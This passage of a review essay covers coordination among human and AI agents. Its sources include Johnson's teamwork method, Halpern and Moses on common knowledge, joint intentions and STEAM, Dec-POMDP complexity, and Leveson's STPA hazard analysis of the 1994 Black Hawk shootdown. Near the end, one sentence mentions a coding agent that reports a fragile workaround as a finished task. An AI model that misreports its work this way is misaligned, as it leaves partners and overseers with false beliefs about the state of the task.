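- **Predictability.** Each party acts so that others can rely on its actions when they plan, and takes their likely actions into account.
- **Directability.** Each party can influence what the others do and accepts influence from them. A warning counts as well as a command.

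Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named observability and directability as the two characteristics that designers must build in from the beginning. Johnson and colleagues connect their three requirements to the ten challenges. Challenges 5, 6 and 9 fall under observability, 1, 2 and 3 under predictability, and 4 and 7 under directability. Challenge 8 applies throughout their approach, and they do not directly address challenge 10, the cost of coordination.

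Their method has these steps:

1. Divide the task into subtasks and list the capacities that each one needs.
2. For each possible performer, judge whether it can do the subtask reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all.
3. Judge whether another party could supply what is missing, make the result more reliable or make the work more efficient.
4. Choose which of these relationships to support, and work out who must observe, predict or direct what.
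5. Build something that meets the requirements, then look for new dependencies that it has created.

A blind person with a guide dog shows why the last step is necessary. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the partnership creates a new need for a way to control where the dog goes.

This approach also suggests which facts about a partner are worth keeping up to date. Johnson and colleagues propose that the relationships between the parties determine what is relevant, and therefore what a particular team's common ground should contain.

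The team used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first automated the grasp by replaying a script, a recorded sequence of actions, but this failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the automation gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then displayed each step in advance and let the operator change, repeat or skip it. Over five competition runs of the task, they used 50 of these scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

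They won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, among 26 teams. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. The robot's partner was also a person who could recognise a bad grasp on sight.

### An example with two AI agents

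Lyu and colleagues reported a Kubernetes case in which agent B copied the faulty geo service just before agent A repaired it. This case shows what the method would produce for AI agents.

| What B's task requires | Can B do it alone? | What A could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Read geo's current version | Yes | Nothing |
| Know whether that version is about to change | No, this depends on A's plan | The list of services it intends to repair (hard dependency) |
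| Create the copy | Yes | Nothing |
| Confirm at the end that copy and original match | Only if B knows when A has finished | A notice of completion (hard), or a warning about the copy (soft) |

The second row creates all three kinds of requirement. For observability, A has to publish its list where B can read it before A changes anything. For predictability, B must be able to rely on the list being complete, and A must be able to rely on B checking it before making a copy. For directability, B needs a way to ask A to repair geo first, or A needs a way to make B wait.

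B needs only a small partner model. For each service it relies on, B has to know whether A intends to change that service and whether A has finished. B does not need to know how A diagnosed the fault.

The last row concerns a chance that A did have to prevent the problem. When its closing check listed the new copy, A could have sent B a short warning. To see that B needed one, A would have had to represent B's goal, which was for the copy to match the version in use.

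These remedies create new dependencies. If B waits for A to finish and A crashes, B could wait forever. So the design also needs a time limit, or software that announces when an agent has dropped out. The Basic Compact includes a similar duty to tell partners before withdrawing.

### How far the requirements carry over

AI agents have an advantage over human crews in that they can exchange complete files, tool outputs and plans word for word, while people have to summarise from memory. An agent in Veronica's position could easily have attached a list of everything it sent to Dave. Exact copying gives both parties the same text, but they may still interpret it differently.

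Agents may also be copies of the same model. Two copies might be able to predict each other by each asking what it would do itself, a shortcut that seldom works between people and machines. But each copy acts on its own context, so each would have to ask what it would do with the other's instructions and information. This is closer to taking the other's point of view, which Klein and colleagues consider more powerful than assuming that others see events as we do. Copies may also share a mistake, and if both misread an instruction in the same way, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Experiments are needed to show whether copies work together better.

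In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that agents might one day join a team the way a young child can. They expected such agents to interpret language literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance, and they described agents of the time as blind to the limits of their own competence. They gave the example of a traveller who wants the least confusing route, a request that navigation services could not understand. Current language models can understand it, but they would still need enough common ground with the traveller to know which landmarks the traveller would recognise. The description of agents as blind to their limits seems to have held up better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, recent models often kept answering from an outdated text even after a notice that the file had changed.

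Charles Billings and David Woods raised a more basic difficulty. They argued that human-agent teams will always be hard to design because people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate. They were also sceptical of automation that monitors a person's state and adjusts to it. Klein and colleagues, including Woods, accept the asymmetry in both the chapter and the article. In reply, they point to attempts to narrow it, such as inferring a person's mental state from physiological measurements, and suggest that this work at least shows how difficult the problem is. They expect agents to be able to enter only a diminished form of the Basic Compact.

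Two AI agents do not face this asymmetry with each other. But Christoffersen and Woods argue that many mixed teams perform adequately only because the people are resourceful in dealing with uncommunicative machines. The brigade commander, for example, realised unprompted that someone might have missed an event. When no person is watching, the agents or the software around them have to check for missed events.

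In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science*, Clancey objects to calling any of this collaboration. He analysed video of a biologist and a geologist working together at a crater in the Canadian Arctic. The geologist identified rocks for the biologist but also pursued his own research, and once refused to let the biologist keep a rock. The biologist checked three times before asking the geologist to carry his samples. Clancey thinks collaboration requires having a project of one's own and being sensitive to the other person's. In his view, agents can coordinate an activity among themselves, but they do not collaborate. He is strict about people too, and describes drivers in a convoy as merely coordinating or perhaps cooperating.

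Klein and colleagues agree that interacting with machines is very different from joint activity among people. They add that designers can borrow from human teamwork without copying every feature of it, just as aircraft engineers need not build flapping wings.

Most of the ten challenges are much the same whether or not AI agents collaborate in Clancey's sense. B needed to know A's plan for geo either way. His objection has more force for soft dependencies. A person who cares how the whole project turns out may pass on a warning that nobody asked for, but an AI agent may do so only if its instructions or training lead it to look beyond its own task. Designers therefore cannot take this part of the Basic Compact for granted.

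## Formal theories of what agents must know about each other

Klein and colleagues describe the duty to keep partners informed as part of a tacit agreement. Computer scientists have tried to derive such duties from exact definitions of knowledge and goals, and to prove what agents can and can't achieve by exchanging messages. They were writing about networked processors, simulated pilots and idealised planners, not language models.

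### Levels of shared knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define what a processor knows in terms of its history, which is the information it started with and the events it has observed since. A processor knows a fact φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which the processor would have the same history. In this sense a processor cannot know something false, so knowledge is stricter than the beliefs that AI agents act on, which can be false.

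A group can know φ to different degrees:

- **Distributed knowledge.** Someone who knew everything that the members know would know φ. On the Miami flight, the dispatcher knew that storms threatened the old route and the second controller knew that the aircraft was on it, so together they had distributed knowledge of the danger.
- **Someone knows.** At least one member knows φ.
- **Everyone knows**, written Eφ.
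- **Everyone knows that everyone knows**, written E²φ, and so on up to Eᵏφ for k repetitions.
- **Common knowledge**, written Cφ. Eᵏφ holds for every k, without end.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that these levels have practical effects. In a group of children, only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. Alice and Bob already knew that someone was muddy, because each could see the other. But Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud at all, so she didn't know that Bob knew. After the announcement, Alice learns from Bob's first "no" that he sees mud on someone else, which must be her because the other children are clean. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes"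 to the second question. With k muddy children, they need Eᵏ knowledge that someone is muddy, rather than just Eᵏ⁻¹, to work out the answer.

If the father had told each child privately, it wouldn't have helped. A lead agent makes the same mistake when it sends the same notice to each teammate separately without saying who else received it.

Common knowledge looks impossible for a finite mind. *Common knowledge revisited* notes that each participant would apparently have to learn infinitely many new facts. Halpern and Moses answer with an equivalent definition that refers to itself:

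Cφ ≡ E(φ ∧ Cφ).

The children enter a single state in which each knows that there is mud and that they are all in this state. Clark's shared basis, such as an event that everyone sees everyone else see, works similarly.

If processors share one memory and their knowledge is its contents, all the levels of group knowledge become the same. AI agents share files, but each acts on its own private context, so a line in a shared file doesn't become common knowledge just because every agent could read it.

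### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals, A and B, are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger who may get lost or captured. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. Suppose every message happens to arrive:

1. A proposes an attack at dawn. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet.
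2. B sends an acknowledgement. A now knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and now A can't tell whether this message arrived.

Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and the sender of the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived. The generals can reach Eᵏ (k levels of "everyone knows") for any finite k, but never common knowledge.

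Halpern and Moses prove that any scheme that rules out a lone attack rules out every attack. Suppose a scheme guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that on some night they attack after d deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since the scheme never lets one general attack alone, the other would have attacked too. They would therefore attack after d − 1 deliveries, and by the same argument after d − 2, and finally after none. But without any messages they have no plan to attack, so they can never attack under such a scheme.

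*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that unreliable messages can't guarantee a simultaneous attack, because that guarantee requires common knowledge of the attack, which such messages can't create.

Reliable delivery isn't enough either if there is no limit on how long it takes. Even a small uncertainty about delivery time prevents common knowledge. Suppose a message without a timestamp arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both parties know this. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" then takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. If they shared a clock, the sender could state the sending time in the message, and the fact that it was sent would become common knowledge ε seconds after that time. Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking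 they never gain new common knowledge, and neither do people.

### Weaker states that suffice in practice

Computers nevertheless coordinate routinely. Halpern and Moses explain that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and they define weaker states of knowledge for less demanding tasks.

| State | When the members learn the fact | What can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | All within ε seconds of one another | A broadcast that reaches everyone within a known interval of length ε |
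| Eventual common knowledge | Each at some time, with no deadline | A broadcast that is certain to reach everyone eventually |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each by time T on their own clock | Known limits on delivery time and on the difference between clocks |

In each state, the members also know that the others will reach it on the same terms. A timestamp can refer to a numbered phase of work, such as "the end of phase 2", so agents working in rounds could use timestamps without accurate clocks.

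All these examples depend on messages arriving. If messages can go missing, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other will eventually follow, so they have to accept a small risk that one attacks alone. Suppose A decides to attack in any case and sends three messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of getting lost. B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and nobody needs to send an acknowledgement.

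Few tasks for AI agents require exact simultaneity, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It mainly shows that designers shouldn't seek certainty by adding acknowledgements. Time limits are likely to matter more. If every teammate in a Claude Code session were certain to read its mailbox eventually, a broadcast could produce eventual common knowledge. But if there were no limit on how long an agent might take to read the message, the broadcast couldn't guarantee that all of them would act within a fixed period.

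Harm can also occur before all agents have the same information. Halpern and Moses describe databases whose sites record the same transaction at slightly different times. During this "window of vulnerability", the sites have inconsistent histories, and a program that acts on one of them may make a mistake that later updates do not undo.

### Joint persistent goals and the duty to tell

Cohen, Levesque and Nunes asked what keeps a team together once its members have agreed on a goal. Their central concept is the joint persistent goal. It uses mutual belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs that may be false. Let p be the goal and q the condition that makes it worth pursuing. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, summarises the definition in three conditions:

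1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds p as a *weak goal*.

A member holds p as a weak goal if it either believes that p is still false and wants p to become true, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this a mutual belief.

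The duty to tell follows from these definitions. Suppose three coding agents are looking for the cause of a failed test, and one finds it. That agent no longer believes the goal is unachieved, so it can't hold the goal in the ordinary way. But the other two don't know about the discovery, so the third condition still requires the agent to hold the weak goal. It can do so only by committing itself to making the discovery mutual, and since the others can't see its private beliefs, it will normally have to send a message. The same applies if it finds that the cause can't be established from the available logs, or that the user has deleted the feature and q is now false. It then has no reason to keep searching, but it still has to tell the others.

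A simpler definition based only on mutual belief couldn't describe a moment when one agent has changed its mind and its partner hasn't, because mutual beliefs are symmetrical by definition, as Hoffman (2003) points out in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*. The theory also predicts which kinds of communication a team will often need, which Levesque and colleagues consider an important consequence.

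The duty ends only when the belief is mutual, and mutual belief, like common knowledge, has infinitely many levels. If messages are unreliable, an agent might have to keep trying for ever. Tambe acknowledges the problem, cites Halpern and Moses, and leaves it for future work.

The duty also depends on the agent noticing that something relevant has changed. In the Kubernetes case, even if the two agents had shared the goal of leaving every service and copy on the right version, B would still have announced in good faith that its part was done. A saw no problem with the copy. The theory covers only what an agent should do after it notices such a problem.

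### How STEAM decided when to tell

Tambe applied the theory in STEAM (Shell for TEAMwork) after simulated helicopter pilots in a military training exercise kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one case, a commander ended a battle and flew home without his company. In another, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. The developers had written separate coordination rules for each task, and each new failure seemed to require another rule.

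STEAM gave every pilot the same general model of teamwork. The pilots normally began a team activity only after the leader had proposed it and every member had confirmed, and they could end it only by updating a record of what the team mutually believed. Each pilot kept its own copy of the record. If a pilot discovered something that ended the activity and wasn't yet in the record, it had to consider telling the others. For example, a pilot that saw enemy tanks on the route would announce that the flight plan no longer worked and give the tanks' position so the others could avoid them.

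STEAM also recorded how each role contributed to the plan. If the plan needed both a scout and a waiting group, losing the scout made it impossible, so the pilots would look for a replacement or go home.

Telling the others everything would have been expensive, and risky near an enemy who might be listening. Tambe therefore let the pilots weigh each message. Let u be the probability that the team doesn't already know the fact, M the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and c the cost of sending. If B is the benefit of ending the activity properly, then staying silent is worth B − uM on average and telling is worth B − c. A pilot should tell if

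u × M > c.

This resembles the rule for sending updates in the previous section and explains some of the pilots' sensible habits. They announced that they had reached a point on the route when visibility was poor, but not in clear weather, when the others could see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They always reported tanks, even when the others had probably seen them, because M was so large.

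If the pilot isn't sure that the event ends the activity, the rule becomes

d × u × M > c + (1 − d) × N,

where d is the probability that it does and N is the nuisance of a false alarm. When d is low, STEAM can send a milder message that reports only a threat to the plan.

Tambe compared teams that used these rules with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that sent only the messages with the highest stakes. He ran four pilots under six sets of conditions that differed in factors such as visibility and the penalty for sending radio messages. The teams using the rules completed the mission every time. So did the cautious teams, but they sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation couldn't keep up with real time on the same computer. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle even under normal conditions,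 because one message that the others needed was never sent.

In another scenario, with transport helicopters, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, fewer than STEAM sent. But the team went wrong when the transports arrived late. So an amount of communication that seems sufficient in one test can be too little in another.

These results show that the theory can guide a working system and that selective communication can save a lot of messages. But the results depend on good estimates. STEAM used rough values such as "low" and "high", and programmers supplied the costs. Its estimate of u was based on the assumption that pilots in the same place saw the same things. This is reasonable for identical simulated pilots, but language-model agents on the same project may have read completely different files.

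### SharedPlans

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a different theory, SharedPlans, which Tambe summarises and partly adopts. In it, each member has ordinary intentions to do its own actions and also *intends that* its partners, or the group, succeed in theirs, with no joint state of commitment. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the task and that they have agreed on a recipe, the set of steps that accomplishes it. For each step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan of its own. The other members believe it has a workable recipe and intend that it succeed, but needn't know the recipe. Teams usually have only a partial SharedPlan, and much of their communication fills the gaps.

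The theory of joint intentions includes the duty to announce that a step is finished in its definition of a joint intention, whereas an agent using SharedPlans has to infer that duty. The agent intends that the team do the next step, sees that the team can't start until everyone knows the current step is finished, and therefore tells them. This takes more reasoning, but the same reasoning covers messages that joint intentions don't require, such as reports of the tanks' position. STEAM's programmers simplified this reasoning by listing in advance which information each step needed.

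A joint goal alone also doesn't stop members from using methods that cancel each other out. SharedPlans prevents this by requiring members to agree on the recipe. In STEAM, the team similarly forms a new joint intention for each step it performs together.

According to SharedPlans, an agent needs to know that a capable partner is handling a step, but not how the partner will do it. This works only if the details of one agent's method don't affect another's. In the Kubernetes case they did, because A's list of services to repair was part of its own recipe and B needed one line of it.

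### Why planning with partners is hard

Decision theorists instead ask which action gives the best result on average and what an agent would have to know to find it.

The usual model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent chooses an action. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, which the whole team shares. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. An agent's policy specifies its action after every possible sequence of its own observations, and the aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

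With two agents and one step left, agent 1's expected reward for action a₁ is

V(a₁ | h₁) = Σ P(s, h₂ | h₁) × R(s, a₁, π₂(h₂)),

where h₁ and h₂ are what the agents have observed so far, π₂ is agent 2's policy, R is the reward, and the sum covers every combination of s and h₂. So agent 1 has to estimate what agent 2 has seen, and also what agent 2 would do after seeing it.

Suppose someone asks for a fix that either of two agents could apply. If exactly one applies it, the team gains 5. If both do, the fixes clash and the team loses 10. If neither does, nothing changes. Let r be the probability that the partner applies the fix. Acting is worth 5(1 − r) − 10r, or 5 − 15r, and waiting is worth 5r, so acting is better only if r is below one quarter. If the partner applies the fix exactly when it has seen the request, r is the probability that it has seen the request. An agent may understand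 the fix perfectly and still choose wrongly because it doesn't know what its partner has read.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions at each of five steps, an agent must choose an action for each of 31 possible histories, so it has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. A pair of such agents has the square of that number, more than four quintillion.

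This leaves open whether a clever algorithm could avoid most of the search. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that no algorithm can solve every such problem with two or more agents and a limited number of steps in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is complete for NEXP, a class of very hard problems, and an exact solution probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Known methods solve the single-agent version in only exponential time. Agents that all have the same information face this easier problem, so the extra difficulty comes from their separate observations.

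The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a grid so that all neighbours match. In the task, each agent sees one random position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which position its partner sees. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or mismatched tiles for neighbouring positions. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both work from the same complete and valid covering. Each agent's answer therefore has to fit its partner's answer for every position the partner might have seen. The grid can be enormous even when its description is short.

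Bernstein and colleagues also assume that a single planner works out both policies in advance, so that each suits the other. Two AI agents that start work separately have no such planner. However, the result concerns finding the best possible plan for the hardest problems. Agents may still be able to find a good enough plan for an ordinary task, as Tambe's pilots did without solving a Dec-POMDP.

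### How many levels of belief to model

Without a joint planner, agent 1 has to work out what agent 2 will do. That may depend on what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do, which depends on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 expects, and so on. A common solution is to stop this reasoning at a fixed depth. At the lowest level, an agent assumes that its partner follows a simple rule. One level up, an agent assumes that its partner makes that assumption about it.

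Designers stop early because each further level of nested belief requires many more models. In a team of ten, each agent models nine partners, for a total of 90 models. If each agent also represents what each partner believes about each of that partner's teammates, the team needs 810 more. The extra levels also depend on increasingly indirect evidence, so an error at one level carries over to those above it.

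No theorem gives a depth that is sufficient for every task. The children with muddy foreheads need as many levels as there are muddy children, and the generals would need infinitely many. But most of the failures described so far involve only one or two levels. B didn't know A's plan for geo, and Gary was wrong about what Dave knew. The driver in the convoy who hesitates to stop, in case the leader concludes that he knows the way, needs a third level. So a modest depth seems sensible for AI agents, provided they ask when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

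### When to check an old report

An agent that has learned something about its partner still has to decide how long to rely on it. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a partner's state changes at random, on average λ times per minute. The probability that a report of age τ is stale is then

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

Let λ be 0.1 per minute, or six changes an hour. Acting on a stale report costs 20 units, and checking costs 1.

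| Age of report | Probability that it is stale | Expected loss without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| 1 minute | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 7.9 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 12.6 |

Checking is worthwhile once 20 × (1 − e^(−0.1τ)) exceeds 1, which happens after about 31 seconds. When a check takes little effort compared with the loss, the threshold is roughly the effort of the check divided by the product of λ and the loss. An agent should therefore check sooner if its partner is busier or the mistake would be more serious.

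An agent can check a partner less often if the partner reports its own changes. If the partner announces 90% of them immediately and misses the rest at random, unannounced changes occur at only 0.01 per minute. An agent that has heard nothing can then wait about five minutes before a check is worthwhile. This is one way to quantify the benefit of the duty to tell.

The calculation assumes that:

- changes occur independently and at a constant, known rate;
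- the state never changes back (if it flipped between two values at the same rate, a five-minute-old report would be wrong about 32% of the time);
- every stale report causes the same loss;
- a check is always accurate.

It also assumes that the agent acts as soon as it has checked. Suppose it needs another minute to write its command, whether or not it checks first. The threshold changes only slightly, to about 34 seconds, but even after a check the state has a 9.5% chance of changing before the agent acts. The expected loss is 1.9 units, almost twice the loss from the check itself. Checking again would leave another delay in which the state could change, unless something prevents the change or rejects the command if the state has changed, as version checks do.

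Real partners also don't act at random. In the Kubernetes case, A was about to repair geo when B copied it, so B would have learned very little from an average rate of change.

### What the proofs assume about the agents

The impossibility results carry over to language models more easily than the positive ones. Halpern and Moses prove that messages can't create common knowledge under any definition in which an agent's knowledge depends only on its history and is always true. A better model can't get round this by reasoning harder, because the missing information isn't in its context. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, whereas Halpern and Moses analyse agents that follow fixed rules, but they say their definitions and results extend straightforwardly to random behaviour.

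The positive results need more from the agents, because the standard definition assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its history, however long it would take to work out. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that this ignores computing power. A language model may have a fact in its context and fail to use it, as the models tested by Liu and colleagues often did with warnings about changed files. An agent can also lose part of its history if its software shortens the context to save space. So a proof that an agent has received enough information to act correctly doesn't guarantee that it will.

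Agents must also be able to rely on one another's reasoning. Alice can conclude that she is muddy only because she is certain that Bob is truthful, looks carefully and would have worked out the answer. If he might have said "no" because he wasn't paying attention, his answer doesn't prove that she is muddy. Longer chains of inference are more fragile, since every agent in them must reason correctly and the others must know that it does. Language-model agents are probably safer stating a conclusion than expecting a partner to infer it from silence.

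Joint intentions require agents to be reliable in a different way, by recognising when a goal has ended and reporting it truthfully. A coding agent that reports a fragile workaround as a finished task has fulfilled its duty to tell its partners but has given them a false belief. Tambe notes that theories of joint intentions are meant as specifications for designing agents, not as programs to run directly.

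## Hazard analysis of several controllers with different models

Formal theories derive what agents can achieve from what they know. Safety engineers often work backward from a harm, asking which beliefs could lead a controller to cause it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an influential method for doing this.

### Accidents as failures of control

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that the traditional search for the part that broke misses accidents in which every part works. In Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe as long as its controllers enforce certain constraints, for example that fighter pilots never fire on friendly aircraft. When an accident happens, the controls didn't enforce a constraint, and investigators have to find out why. Controllers form a hierarchy, from software and operators up to managers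 and regulators, in which each level sends instructions down and needs feedback from below.

Every controller also needs a process model. If the model doesn't match the process, the controller can go wrong in four ways:

- It gives an unsafe command.
- It doesn't give a command that safety requires.
- It gives the right command too early or too late.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

A controller's process model may be wrong from the start. It may also become wrong because feedback is missing, inaccurate or late, or because the controller misinterprets it. Leveson adds that when several controllers share a process, their models must be consistent with one another as well as with the process.

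In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One pilot followed the system and the other followed the controller. They would have avoided the collision if both had followed the system or if both had followed the controller.

Leveson adopts Leplat's idea that accidents are most likely where two controllers influence the same process or where their separate processes meet. One study of the steel industry found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although these were only a small part of all activity areas. In one steel plant, a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to fix it. Before an Airbus A320 crashed in Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system,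 and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot didn't, so the aircraft entered the wrong mode, which contributed to the crash.

### The friendly fire accident over Iraq

Leveson's most detailed example is from April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the equipment apparently worked, except perhaps for part of the electronic identification system. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to track and direct other aircraft, was supervising the no-fly zone.

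The helicopter pilots reported to the AWACS when they entered the zone. They landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and later reported that they were flying on from "Whiskey" to "Lima", code names for Zakhu and the town of Irbil. Their radar signal then faded among the mountains.

The F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters and picked up a slow, low-flying contact. The lead pilot checked it electronically, got no reliable friendly response and reported it twice to the AWACS. The controllers answered "clean there" (nothing on radar) and then "hits there" (a radar return), but didn't say that the contact might be friendly. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and told his wingman to prepare to fire. The shooting came seven minutes after the first contact.

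| Who | What they believed | What was true | What could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly aircraft had entered before them | The helicopters had an exception to that rule | The helicopters' flight plan, or a warning from the AWACS |
| Helicopter pilots | The AWACS crew were following their reported route | The controller didn't know where "Lima" was | A reply that showed whether he had understood |
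| AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone | The helicopters were near its edge | They were deep inside | Continuous radar contact or position reports |
| AWACS controller for flights inside the zone | Only the F-15s were there | The helicopters were there too | A handover from the other controller |
| Commander's representative on the AWACS | The helicopters had landed, and the F-15 pilots would ask before firing | The helicopters were flying, and the pilots didn't ask | A current position, and a request from the pilots |

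The F-15 pilots had been informed several times, wrongly, that they would be the first aircraft in the zone. Written rules barred other aircraft from entering before fighters had searched it, and the day's schedule listed the F-15s first. Two officers also told the lead pilot, at different times, that nothing had changed. Leveson suggests that the pilots may simply have believed what they were told. The AWACS crew's silence then seemed to confirm it, although a crew that had lost track of the helicopters would also have been silent.

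The pilots also misunderstood each other. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and took the answer "Tally two" as a yes. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

Many of these false beliefs began higher up. Each evening the Army sent a list of the next day's helicopter flights to a joint operations centre, but there was no procedure for passing it on to the Air Force officers who controlled the zone. The F-16 squadrons asked for the list because they often flew low enough to meet helicopters, but the F-15 squadrons across the street didn't ask for it. The officer who used to coordinate the two services had left after a change of mission in 1991, and nobody had taken over his duties.

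For at least two years, the Army had also received a version of the daily orders that left out a new identification code. Leveson calls this *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes and related parts don't. Two AI agents that load different versions of a project's instructions could have the same problem.

Another cause was that the AWACS controllers had stopped handing helicopters over to the colleague responsible for the inside of the zone, because helicopters usually spent only a few minutes at its edge. This shortcut had worked efficiently for years, but it no longer did once the helicopters flew further in.

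According to Leveson, the F-15 pilots in this accident broke the rules by not identifying the helicopters properly and by not asking for guidance, even though the helicopters posed no immediate threat. An accurate warning from the AWACS would probably still have prevented the attack. Leveson also warns that much of the testimony came from people who faced possible prosecution.

Many of the later changes improved feedback. AWACS crews had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters periodically. Helicopter pilots had to confirm radio contact at least every twenty minutes in flight, and fighter pilots had to use a radio frequency that the helicopters could hear.

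### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same ideas before an accident happens. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and where feedback comes from.
3. Identify unsafe control actions by applying the four kinds of error to each command.
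4. Identify loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

In the last step, analysts complete prompts such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". They then turn the results into requirements, for example that a controller shall not give a certain command under certain conditions.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give an example with drones in which software proposes a plan and a human operator approves it. Approval is unsafe if it comes so late that the plan no longer suits the mission. This could happen if the software revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version, even if the operator is careful and each revision is an improvement.

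### Extending the method to coordination

Standard STPA gives little guidance on analyzing how controllers coordinate. Kip Johnson's MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), adds steps for decision-makers who depend on one another. His method, STPA-Coordination, uses four cases of flawed coordination and a checklist of nine elements. He applied it to the integration of drones into military and civil flight operations, and used a related method to study a 2003 friendly fire accident involving a Patriot missile. He reports that both studies produced insights the official analyses had missed.

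In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied STPA-Coordination to a course for drone operators. They observed operators controlling up to three drones in simulators and real flights. The operators took turns at two roles, one for the mission and one for the vehicles.

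Some operators mistook a colleague's suggestion for an order, or an order for a suggestion, particularly when switching roles. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether the drones would continue a task, even though the automatic fallback procedures worked reliably. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show more clearly who has authority and what each drone is doing.

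They also conclude that adding the method to simulator training improved understanding and coordination. Observations from a course can't show whether the method or ordinary practice caused the improvement. The findings mostly concern people's beliefs about each other and about the drones, not the drones' models of one another.

### Nine ways that controllers collaborate

Kopeikin and his colleagues identified nine "collaborative control dynamics", ways controllers work together that a hazard analysis should cover. The examples below illustrate them with AI agents.

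| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Keeping the controllers' models consistent | Two agents have the same version of a plan |
| Lateral coordination | Coordinating directly with one another | Agents exchange messages without a lead agent |
| Mutually closing control loops | Helping each other to act or get feedback | One agent deploys and another reports errors |
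| Shared authority | Controlling the same thing together | Either agent may restart a server |
| Transfer of authority | Handing over control | An agent passes an incident to another |
| Dynamic authority | Changing who may do what | An agent gains permission to deploy in an emergency |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Changing who supervises whom | A teammate takes over as lead |
| Dynamic membership | Joining or leaving | A session ends halfway through a task |
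| Dynamic connectivity | Gaining or losing links | An agent loses access to the message system |

Cognitive alignment is closest to common ground. In the diagrams by Kopeikin and colleagues, each controller has models of the process, its collaborators, other controllers and the environment. Two controllers can therefore agree about the process and still be wrong about each other. For example, the helicopter pilots knew where they were but were wrong about what the AWACS crew knew.

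As with common ground, the models need to agree only where one controller's action depends on another's. They also need to be accurate, because controllers can agree on something false. The F-15 pilots and the commander's representative on the AWACS both thought no friendly helicopters were flying in the area, so comparing their beliefs wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

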